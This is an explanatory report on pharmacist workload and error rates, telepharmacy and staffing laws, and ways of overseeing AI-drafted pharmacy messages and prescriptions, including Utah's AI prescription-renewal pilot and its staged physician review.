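Research from before LLMs suggests that heavy workloads make errors more likely. Malone and colleagues (2007), in *Pharmacist workload and pharmacy characteristics associated with the dispensing of potentially clinically important drug-drug interactions*, studied 672 pharmacies in 18 US metropolitan areas. Each additional prescription per pharmacist-hour was associated with a 3% higher risk of dispensing two drugs that might interact harmfully. If the relationship is the same at every workload, the risk would be about 19% higher at 20 prescriptions an hour than at 14 (1.03^6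 ≈ 1.19).

The study compared different pharmacies, so workload may not explain all of the difference. Busy pharmacies might have older software, or sicker patients who take more medications. Some of the dispensed drug combinations may also have been reasonable because a doctor was monitoring the patient.

*Frequency of and risk factors for medication errors by pharmacists during order verification in a tertiary care medical center* (Gorbach et al., 2015) covers nearly 1.9 million medication orders verified by 50 pharmacists at one hospital. The hospital identified 92 errors, or about 4.9 per 100,000 orders. The risk was highest when a pharmacist verified more than 400 orders in a shift. A pharmacist who verifies 400 orders in eight hours has an average of 72 seconds for each, including interruptions.

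The true number of errors was probably higher, because the researchers could count only the errors that were discovered. It would also be wrong to treat 400 as a safe limit elsewhere, because hospital orders differ from retail prescriptions, and 400 routine refills may be less work than 150 orders for intensive care patients.

Neither study covers what happens when AI takes over part of the job. AI could make the same number of prescriptions easier to check if it saves pharmacists typing and searching, but if it only gives them more output to approve, the risk could rise in the way these studies suggest.

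### Error rates at telepharmacies

Few studies have counted dispensing errors in remote pharmacy services. *The Dispensing Error Rate in an App-Based, Semaglutide-Supported Weight-Loss Service* cites a 2024 analysis that pooled 62 studies, only one of which assessed a remote service. The analysis estimated that 1.6% of dispensing worldwide involves an error. Rates in the studies ranged from 0% to 33%, largely because some researchers divided errors by the number of prescriptions and others by the number of patients or doses. If 100 patients receive five prescriptions each and five of the 500 are wrong, the error rate is 1% per prescription but up to 5% per patient.

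The most direct comparison of error rates comes from North Dakota. Friesner and colleagues (2011), in *Do remote community telepharmacies have higher medication error rates than traditional community pharmacies?*, used reports from January 2005 to September 2008. Remote telepharmacy sites reported 631 errors in 47,078 prescriptions (1.34%), and conventional pharmacies reported 1,002 in 123,346 (0.81%), a difference of about 53 errors per 10,000 prescriptions.

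The difference is large enough to take seriously, but it doesn't prove that distance caused the errors. The pharmacies reported their own mistakes, so a site that recorded them more diligently would appear to have more errors. The technology is also about 20 years old, and cameras have improved since then, though a remote pharmacist today may have to check far more prescriptions than a small North Dakota site produced.

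A more recent study, *Telepharmacy and Quality of Medication Use in Rural Areas, 2013–2019*, compared rural telepharmacies with the conventional pharmacies that supported them. Telepharmacy patients did no worse on measures of whether they kept taking their medicines and whether those medicines were appropriate. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, the telepharmacies did better on one measure, statin use among people with diabetes.

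This is reassuring about access to medicines, but it isn't evidence about the accuracy of the final check, because a patient who collected the wrong strength every month would still appear to be taking her medicine as prescribed. The researchers also caution that they may have had too little data to detect a difference in the use of high-risk medicines.

### Quota and staffing laws

California has tried to limit pressure on pharmacists directly. Senate Bill 362, in force since 2022, prohibits community pharmacy chains with at least 75 stores in the state from setting quotas for work that requires a pharmacist's or technician's licence. A quota is a fixed number or formula that the chain uses to measure how many times an individual performs a task.

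A chain that told each pharmacist to approve 80 AI drafts an hour would probably break this law, but it might not if its software added 80 drafts an hour to the queue without setting a number to approve. The pharmacist could feel just as much pressure, particularly if a clock on the screen shows how long each patient has been waiting. An online pharmacy with no stores in California may not count as a chain community pharmacy.

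Another California law, Assembly Bill 1286 of 2023, generally requires these chains to have at least one clerk or technician working only on pharmacy tasks whenever the pharmacy is open. It also lets the pharmacist in charge make staffing decisions to prevent fatigue and distraction. This authority is more flexible than a fixed limit because the pharmacist in charge could ask for help on a day when the software produces unusually many drafts. But requiring at least one helper at each store does little to help a pharmacist who reviews drafts for 50 stores from home.

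Some states instead limit how many technicians a pharmacist may supervise. In 2019 Texas allowed up to four per pharmacist. The National Association of Chain Drug Stores (NACDS) wanted the state to abolish the limit, and reports that the board told its staff to draft a rule to do so (NACDS, 2019). The chains can reasonably argue that a fixed ratio doesn't account for what the technicians do or how experienced they are.

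AI gives critics of these ratios another argument, because the ratios limit the number of technicians but not how much they produce. Four technicians with AI may type as many prescriptions as ten without it. The pharmacy would still comply with a four-to-one limit, but the pharmacist would have two and a half times as much to check.

A limit on prescriptions is more relevant, and a 2017 bill in the Texas Legislature proposed one for remote dispensing sites. A site that averaged more than 125 prescriptions a day over a year would have to apply for a licence as a Class A pharmacy, the state's category for ordinary community pharmacies. The bill also counted the site's technicians towards the supervising pharmacy's technician-to-pharmacist ratio, so a company could not use a remote site to get around the technician limit.

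Even a limit like this applies to the site, not the pharmacist. Reviewing 125 prescriptions at 45 seconds each takes just over an hour and a half, so a pharmacist who covers six such sites has more than nine hours of reviewing to do. NABP advises states against volume limits on remote sites because they may restrict patients' access. Limiting the total work assigned to each pharmacist would address that concern better, since a busy site could stay open if the company added another pharmacist.

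### Ohio's proposal for remote processing

Rules that the Ohio Board of Pharmacy proposed in August 2026 would let pharmacists, interns and technicians process prescriptions from home or another place that protects patients' information. They could enter and verify prescriptions, perform drug utilization reviews and contact prescribers, as far as their licences allow, but they could not dispense drugs. They could work in another state if they met that state's licensing requirements and worked for a suitable pharmacy, but not outside the United States and its territories.

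A pharmacy could also contract the work out to a "remote pharmacy" that holds no drugs and only enters, reviews and verifies prescriptions and provides consulting services. One such company could run a shared queue for many unrelated pharmacies. Its pharmacists might never have met the technicians who fill the bottles, and might not know which stores often leave allergies out of the record.

A pharmacist who supervises remote technicians or interns would have to be "readily available" to answer their questions and "fully responsible" for the accuracy of their work. The rule doesn't limit how many of them one pharmacist could supervise. Suppose ten technicians at home each accept 40 AI-suggested directions an hour. A pharmacist who checked all 400 would have nine seconds for each. If a patient received a wrong dose, the pharmacist would be responsible, even though the company decided how many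 technicians to assign.

The proposal would also require the pharmacy to give remote pharmacists secure access to the same patient information and other electronic systems that on-site pharmacists use. Remote pharmacists would have to be able to contact the prescriber too, so a company could not give them just the AI's draft and a button to approve it. The pharmacy would also have to train remote staff and review their competence every year.

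The system would have to identify who reviewed and verified each prescription, and the pharmacy would have to be able to audit remote staff's work. An audit could show that a pharmacist approved 300 prescriptions in an hour, which might not be obvious from the signatures alone. But the proposal doesn't require anyone to look for this, and it doesn't set a speed at which the pharmacy should step in.

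Law firms have generally presented the package as a way to ease staff shortages and rising costs. According to an article on Mondaq (2026), Ohio seems willing to separate some pharmacy work geographically, "but not accountability for those functions". That description is fair, but keeping one pharmacist accountable doesn't give that pharmacist enough time for review.

### Texas's consent rule for telehealth

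A proposed Texas rule, described in another Mondaq article, would require a pharmacist to get a patient's consent before providing a telehealth service by video or telephone. The patient would have to agree to the treatment and to the collection and sharing of data. Consent could be spoken or written, but the pharmacy would have to record it, keep the record for at least two years and produce it within 72 hours if the board asked.

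If explaining and recording consent took 40 seconds per call, a pharmacist who made 90 calls a day would spend an hour a day on it. The explanation might help patients understand what happens to their information, but it would not make the advice more accurate. Some pharmacists might also avoid the paperwork by sending a written message when a call would be safer.

The rule may affect fewer calls than pharmacies feared. On 18 September 2026, NACDS's *Texas* (2026) described it as recently adopted and reported that the governor's office did not consider routine phone consultations about medicines to be telehealth under the new state law. The office had told the board to issue written guidance confirming this. The chains' lobbyists had pressed for that interpretation, and pharmacies would be wise to wait for the guidance before changing their procedures. A scheduled call to manage a patient's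 diabetes might still need consent.

### Access to a pharmacist and the risk of higher quotas

Some places would have no pharmacist without a remote one. A town whose only pharmacy has closed may need just 40 prescriptions a day. Reviewing them at 45 seconds each takes half an hour, which doesn't justify a full-time pharmacist's salary, even with counselling and other work added. A remote pharmacist can cover that town and several others. Otherwise, a patient who needs an antibiotic may have to drive for an hour, wait for the post or go without.

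NABP cites research in which states with looser telepharmacy rules reported fewer areas without a pharmacy. Ohio's proposal would also direct some prescription kiosks to places that need them, by generally keeping kiosks at least ten miles from any existing pharmacy that serves the public, with exceptions that include some socially vulnerable neighbourhoods. The distance rule would protect existing pharmacies from competition, but it might also keep them open, and a staffed pharmacy can do more for patients than a kiosk.

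A slightly higher error rate at a remote site could be worth accepting if the people it serves would otherwise miss their medicine. The argument is much weaker for a company that replaces pharmacists in a city with plenty of pharmacies nearby, because patients would take on any extra risk while the company would get most of the savings.

Whether AI gives pharmacists more time for patients depends on what employers do with the time it saves. In the earlier example, AI drafting saves 51 seconds per reply, so a pharmacist who writes 100 replies a day would save 85 minutes. The pharmacist could spend that time on counselling, or the employer could expect about 73 more replies.

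Employers have an incentive to choose the second. In *Beyond Prescription Volume*, Mostafavi (2026) recalls managing a busy chain pharmacy where the number of prescriptions sold could determine the pharmacy's operational tier and the manager's bonus opportunity. Time spent on a patient's safety could look like lost productivity. He once called a prescriber about a patient who was taking clopidogrel, which prevents clots, with omeprazole, a stomach medicine that can make it less effective. The prescriber switched the patient to a different stomach medicine, but the number of prescriptions verified per hour didn't reflect that work.

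This is one former manager's experience, and chains differ. Mostafavi accepts that pharmacies have to measure volume to stay efficient and solvent, but he wants them to count clinical work too, such as consultations and problems resolved with prescribers. That would be an improvement, though a target for the number of problems found could encourage pharmacists to make unnecessary calls.

A pharmacy could use Ohio's audit records to find pharmacists whose queues leave too little time for each review, and assign more staff. It could also use the records to rank pharmacists by speed and push them to work faster, and a pharmacist who stops to open the original prescription may then rank last.

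## Alternatives to reviewing every output

When AI produces more than pharmacists can read carefully, a pharmacy can hire more pharmacists, send fewer messages, or send some of them unread. Large pharmacies already send automated refill reminders unread. It is harder to decide how much more to send this way and how to find out whether doing so is safe.

### Sorting messages by risk

A mistake in a pick-up reminder usually costs the patient a wasted trip, while a mistake in dosing advice can put her in hospital. A pharmacy could use that difference to decide what to review:

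1. Pharmacists list the topics that always need review, such as doses, symptoms and interactions.
2. They also list the medicines and patients that need it whatever the topic, such as methotrexate, insulin and young children.
3. Software compares each finished draft with both lists and holds any match for a pharmacist.
4. The other messages go out unread.

If 8,000 of a pharmacy's 10,000 daily messages were reminders and delivery notices, and each took 45 seconds to read, exempting them from pharmacist review would save 100 hours of reading a day.

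The software has to sort each message after the AI drafts it, because an AI asked for a simple reminder may add other information. The methotrexate message that said "once daily" was supposed to say only that the capsules were ready.

Some reminders are dangerous even though they contain no advice. If a doctor has stopped a patient's warfarin and the pharmacy doesn't know, the reminder "Your warfarin is ready" may lead her to start taking it again. A pharmacist checking the reminder against the same outdated record would probably miss the problem too.

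### Templates that a pharmacist approves once

A pharmacist can also approve message templates in advance. Software then fills in the patient's name, the drug and the collection time from the pharmacy's records. If the pharmacy uses an LLM, the LLM only chooses which template fits the patient's question.

Reviewing a template once, instead of every message, saves nearly all of the reading. A pharmacist can spend an hour on a template that goes to 50,000 patients, and a bilingual colleague can check the Spanish version once. The LLM doesn't write the messages, so it can't invent facts in them.

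The LLM can still choose the wrong template. Suppose a patient asks how to store her lisinopril and mentions that her lips are swollen. The storage template would correctly answer her question but leave the emergency unaddressed. The system therefore needs a "none of these" option that sends the question to a person, and the LLM has to recognise when to use it.

A fixed template for methotrexate could say "once a week", so that no message tells a patient with arthritis to take it daily. The same template would be wrong for a cancer patient whose regimen calls for doses several days in a row. A mistake in a template also reaches every patient who receives it, though the pharmacy can correct it for all later patients at once.

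### Automatic approval of hospital orders

In hospitals, a pharmacist normally reviews a doctor's order before a nurse gives the first dose. With automatic approval, often called autoverification, software releases some orders without that review. Typically, pharmacists and doctors agree on a list of drugs, with limits on dose, route and patient age. The software approves orders that meet every condition and sends the rest to a pharmacist. Obvious candidates include saline for flushing a drip and a single dose of acetaminophen in the emergency department.

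When software approves an order without a pharmacist's review, the patient gets the medicine sooner and the pharmacist has more time for difficult orders. But an order can be safe by itself and unsafe alongside another. Suppose a patient already takes a hydrocodone tablet that also contains 325 mg of acetaminophen, once every six hours. A doctor then orders 1,000 mg of plain acetaminophen every six hours. The new order comes to 4,000 mg a day, the usual adult maximum, so software that checks only that order will approve it. The patient's total would be 5,300 mg. The software can catch this only if it adds up each ingredient across all the patient's orders.

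ASHP, the American society of hospital pharmacists, has long set a stricter standard. Under its minimum standard for hospital pharmacies, a pharmacist should review each order before the first dose, except in emergencies. Emergencies are exempt because waiting could harm the patient, whereas automatic approval skips the review because the order seems unlikely to need one. Pharmacists set the conditions for automatic approval, which a hospital could argue counts as advance review, but they do this for a type of order without knowing anything about the particular patient.

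### Technician checks

A technician can compare an AI draft with the prescriber's original order and confirm that the patient's name, drug, strength and frequency match. Wisconsin already lets trained technicians check filled bottles in a similar way. The pharmacy spends about as many hours on checking, but pharmacists work fewer of them.

The comparison can catch a copying error, such as "daily" for "weekly", but not a mistake in the doctor's original prescription, so a pharmacist still has to do the drug utilization review (DUR).

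A pharmacy can have a technician make the comparison first and a pharmacist make the clinical judgement afterwards. If the technician catches 70% of copying errors and the pharmacist catches 60% of the rest, 12% get through. But the pharmacist may rely on the technician and compare less carefully. If the pharmacist caught only 20% of the rest, 24% would get through. That is still better than the 40% that would get through if a pharmacist checked alone and caught 60%, but the benefit is much smaller.

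### Sampling after release

A pharmacy can release messages unread and have a pharmacist check a random sample later. Suppose the pharmacist checks 300 and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n random messages contain no errors is (1 − p)^n. The 3/n rule used earlier takes as its upper limit the error rate that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a pharmacy checks a random sample of 300 messages and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%. A pharmacy with a 1% error rate would still get a clean sample of 300 about one time in 20. At 10,000 messages a day, a pharmacy with a clean sample could therefore still be sending up to about 100 wrong ones daily.

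The calculation also assumes that the pharmacist notices every error in the sample. If the pharmacist catches only 60%, the upper limit rises to 3 ÷ (0.6 × 300), or about 1.7%.

Sampling protects especially poorly against rare, severe mistakes. Suppose one message in 20,000 could kill a patient. A sample of 300 would have only a 1.5% chance of including one, yet a pharmacy that sends 500,000 messages a year would send about 25. To bring the upper limit on the rate of fatal errors down to one in 20,000, the pharmacist would have to check 60,000 messages without finding one, which would take 750 hours at 45 seconds each. The result would apply only to the version of the AI that wrote those messages. As with any audit, any fatal error the check found would already have reached the patient.

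A pharmacy can get more from the same review effort by sampling more of the messages about dangerous drugs. This works best for mistakes the pharmacy has anticipated.

### How Utah's trial relaxes review in stages

Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals starts with full review and reduces it as cases accumulate. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. Doctronic's AI may authorise a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal of a medicine that a licensed professional has already prescribed to a Utah resident, but it may not start a new medicine or change a dose.

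The AI can renew only the drugs on an approved list of about 190, which includes treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. The agreement excludes controlled substances. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* adds that the pilot excludes injections, ADHD medicines and pain management drugs. That can't mean all painkillers, because ibuprofen and naproxen are on the list. The list also includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, but not methotrexate.

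The patient verifies her identity and photographs her old label or bottle. The AI compares the photograph with her record in Surescripts, a network that carries prescription information. If the record shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a physician. Otherwise the AI asks her about her health and medicines, then approves the renewal or refers it. She can ask for a physician at any point.

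For the first 250 patients, physicians review every decision before the prescription goes to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends its approvals directly to the pharmacy and physicians review all of them afterwards. After that, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure at each stage, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum score for moving to the next stage.

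Becker's reports the stricter rule mentioned earlier, which requires checking 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The drug list has at least nine classes, so the AI would need at least 2,250 checks before it could act alone in all of them. Both accounts could be right, because the office can amend the procedure in writing.

If physicians found no harmful approvals among 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. And if most of those patients wanted blood pressure tablets, the result would provide little evidence about blood thinners.

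### What the pharmacist still checks in Utah

Doctronic must clearly identify each renewal to the pharmacist as AI-generated. The pharmacist can refer any renewal to a Doctronic physician and must have a direct way to do so. The label is useful because the prescription looks ordinary. It carries a Doctronic physician's name even in the later stages, when the AI decides alone, as pharmacy professor David Nau explains in Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026).

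When dispensing a prescription renewed by AI, a pharmacist still has to consider whether the medicine suits the patient, and can refuse to supply it. The agreement relaxes licensing and telehealth rules for Doctronic and its clinicians, but not the pharmacist's duties.

In the later stages, the pharmacist may be the first licensed person to look at a renewal before the patient takes the medicine. The state has agreed not to act against a Doctronic clinician merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, but the agreement doesn't give the pharmacist similar protection.

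Pharmacists can also find out things that the AI can't. Nau points out that pharmacists know about all the medicines they dispense to a patient and can measure the patient's blood pressure before they dispense more lisinopril. However, a community pharmacist often can't see the patient's blood tests either.

Doctronic has to track how often pharmacists refer its renewals to a physician. A low rate would not by itself show that the renewals were sound, because pharmacists might be too busy to question them.

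A mail-order pharmacy outside Utah that receives an AI renewal from Utah may also have to decide whether the renewal is legally valid before reviewing it clinically. Most state laws assume that a licensed human issued the prescription. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, a law firm's newsletter, asks whether an AI renewal is valid in a state that has not recognised AI prescribing.

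### Results of the Utah trial

The state published results after five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a lab result. They considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and 31% overcautious.

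Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended about 66 renewals that the physician agreed with and six or seven that the physician wanted to know more about. It also made 19 appropriate referrals and nine unnecessary ones. An unnecessary referral takes some of a physician's time. The six or seven doubtful renewals are more worrying, because in the later stages they would go straight to the pharmacy. They wouldn't necessarily have hurt anyone, but the state's figures don't show how many would have.

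Later data are harder to interpret. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), citing an investigation published by the Utah radio station KUER, reports 2,317 requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. That share is lower than the earlier 72%, perhaps partly because some patients gave up or failed the identity check. Reviewers flagged 13 renewals for safety concerns after both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. Those 13 are over 2% of the renewals the AI completed or about 0.6% of all requests, and it is unclear which comparison is right.

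Doctronic claims 97% agreement with physicians and no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's figures for the state. Even if no adverse events occurred in the fewer than 600 renewals completed, the true rate could be as high as one in 200. The company might also never hear about a patient who became ill a month later.

Supporters often cite a study in which Doctronic's treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. Both of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study. It did not cover renewals, so it provides little evidence about whether the AI would notice that a long-standing medicine no longer suits a patient.

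### Criticism and the state's replies

The Utah Medical Licensing Board objected mainly that nobody had consulted it and that a renewal requires clinical judgement. Eleven of its 14 members signed the April letter asking for the trial to stop, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that it had adopted many of their suggestions. KUER noted that the reply did not include those reviewers' overall conclusions.

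Nilesh Desai, a chief pharmacy officer at the University of Miami, would let AI gather the information for a prescription renewal and spot exceptions, but leave the decision to a professional. In Pharmacy Times' *AI Prescription Refills Spark Debate Over Safety, Oversight, and the Future* (2026), he calls a renewal "an important clinical checkpoint." The patient's kidney function may have declined since the last prescription, or another doctor may have added a drug.

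Jaiswal and colleagues, in a medical journal article quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found no public evidence that the system can read laboratory results or physicians' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they write. The drug list includes sacubitril-valsartan, a heart failure medicine that can raise potassium. The AI is supposed to ask whether the patient has had the appropriate blood tests, but she could truthfully answer yes without knowing that her potassium was too high.

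The state's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considers whether to require access to patients' health records, and compares the information available in the pilot with what clinicians usually have when they renew prescriptions. The comparison is fair, since a doctor who approves a renewal between appointments may not look at the whole record, but that doctor can open the record if something seems wrong.

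The patient's own doctor may not know about the renewal, and Nau notes that the doctor would have to look for it. The head of the state's AI office told the licensing board that individual physicians could not opt out, because the patient decides whether to use the service. If a doctor withheld a renewal until the patient had a blood test, the patient could get the medicine through the service anyway.

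Critics also worry about who would pay if the AI made a mistake. Doctronic has malpractice insurance, and Nau says the company has accepted that it and its physicians are liable. The state's agreement preserves patients' legal remedies, but Jaiswal and colleagues report that the company's terms of service cap damages and require individual arbitration. The state's agreement also exempts the AI from the usual telehealth duty to keep medical records and give patients access to them, which could make a claim harder to prove. Health law professor Michelle Mello says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not yet worked out the company's responsibility.

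Defenders emphasise access to care. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least some areas. A renewal costs $4. Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) portrays opponents as doctors resisting affordable care, and points out that patients still need a doctor for a new prescription. Going without blood pressure medicine for a month because no appointment was available is also harmful. A fair evaluation would compare the AI's mistakes with the harm from delayed renewals, but the published results include no comparison group.

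### Where the pilot stands

The signed agreement runs for 12 months, so its first term should have ended around 24 October 2026. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) instead dates the agreement to 6 January, which would put the end of that term in January 2027. Doctronic could ask for one extension of up to a year. Nonalgorithmic still described the service as operating on 19 November, but didn't mention an extension.

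The AI may have rarely or never acted alone. *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (Origo, 2026), a Hungarian news article from October, reports that a physician still had to approve every renewal before it reached the pharmacy. If so, the absence of reported harm is evidence about the AI combined with physician review, and the AI's safety without that review is still unknown.

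Utah has meanwhile changed parts of its approach. It dropped two drugs from Doctronic's list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). In October it approved three more health care pilots, one of which lets Nolla Health's AI prescribe eight acne creams and gels to patients who have not had them before. Nolla met with the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

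| Stage | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (new acne prescriptions) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician reviews before release | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews all afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Physician reviews a sample | 5–10% monthly | At least 10% monthly |

If Nolla's first 100 patients had no problems, the true problem rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3%. That may be acceptable when the likely harm is red or peeling skin, but it would be far too high for a blood thinner.

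Another new pilot, run by August AI, is closer to Doctronic's. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes AI refills of non-controlled medicines for adults with stable conditions. HealthDay reports that August AI needs written approval from regulators before it reduces human review. This requirement is a better safeguard than a patient count alone, provided the regulators examine the errors as well as the agreement rate. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the state's wider programme will use third-party evaluators.

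### Proportionate or universal review

The National Association of Chain Drug Stores (NACDS), a US trade group, asked for a "risk-proportionate national framework" in 2026 comments to the federal office that coordinates health information technology. For AI that does not count as a medical device, it wants expectations for oversight and documentation to vary with risk. It also wants the government to avoid duplicating existing rules and to pay pharmacists for clinical services that use AI. Its public summary doesn't specify which pharmacy tasks would fall under each level of risk.

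The chains would save money under such a system, but the argument has merit whoever makes it. Take the pharmacy with 10,000 daily messages again, and suppose that 40 of its 2,000 clinical messages and eight of its 8,000 reminders are wrong. Its pharmacists have 25 hours a day for review. They could spend nine seconds on every message or 45 seconds on each clinical one. If they catch 20% of errors in nine seconds and 60% in 45, the results would be:

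| Approach | Pharmacist-hours a day | Errors released |
|---|---|---|
| Quick review of everything | 25 | About 38 |
| Careful review of clinical messages only | 25 | 24 |
| Careful review of everything | 125 | About 19 |

With the same staff, sorting by risk prevents 14 more errors a day than universal review. Careful universal review is safest, but it takes another 100 hours to prevent about five more errors, all in reminders. Most pharmacies could protect patients better by spending those hours on counselling.

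These made-up figures assume that the software sorts every message correctly. If it misclassified a quarter of the faulty clinical messages as reminders, the pharmacy would release 30 errors instead of 24. That is still fewer than with quick universal review, but the extra six could be the most dangerous ones. For example, the software could missort a refill notice for a patient whose methotrexate dose has just changed, because it looks very much like any other refill notice.

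The best argument for universal review is that deciding an output is low-risk is itself a clinical judgement, and software may make it with less information than a pharmacist has. A pharmacist who reads everything may also notice a problem that nobody thought to list. The argument is particularly strong for DUR, and ASHP's standard on first doses reflects it. In states that reserve DUR for pharmacists, a pharmacy can sort its messages by risk, but a pharmacist must still review every prescription.

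Tiers can also shift over time. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which people accept one use of AI and soon have much more of it than they expected. A pharmacy that starts by sending reminders without review might add storage advice, then advice on missed doses, because nobody has reported a problem. If no pharmacist reads the messages, a lack of reports is weak evidence that they are safe. The pharmacy should at least have pharmacists check a large sample of missed-dose replies before it stops reviewing them, and return to full review whenever it changes the model.
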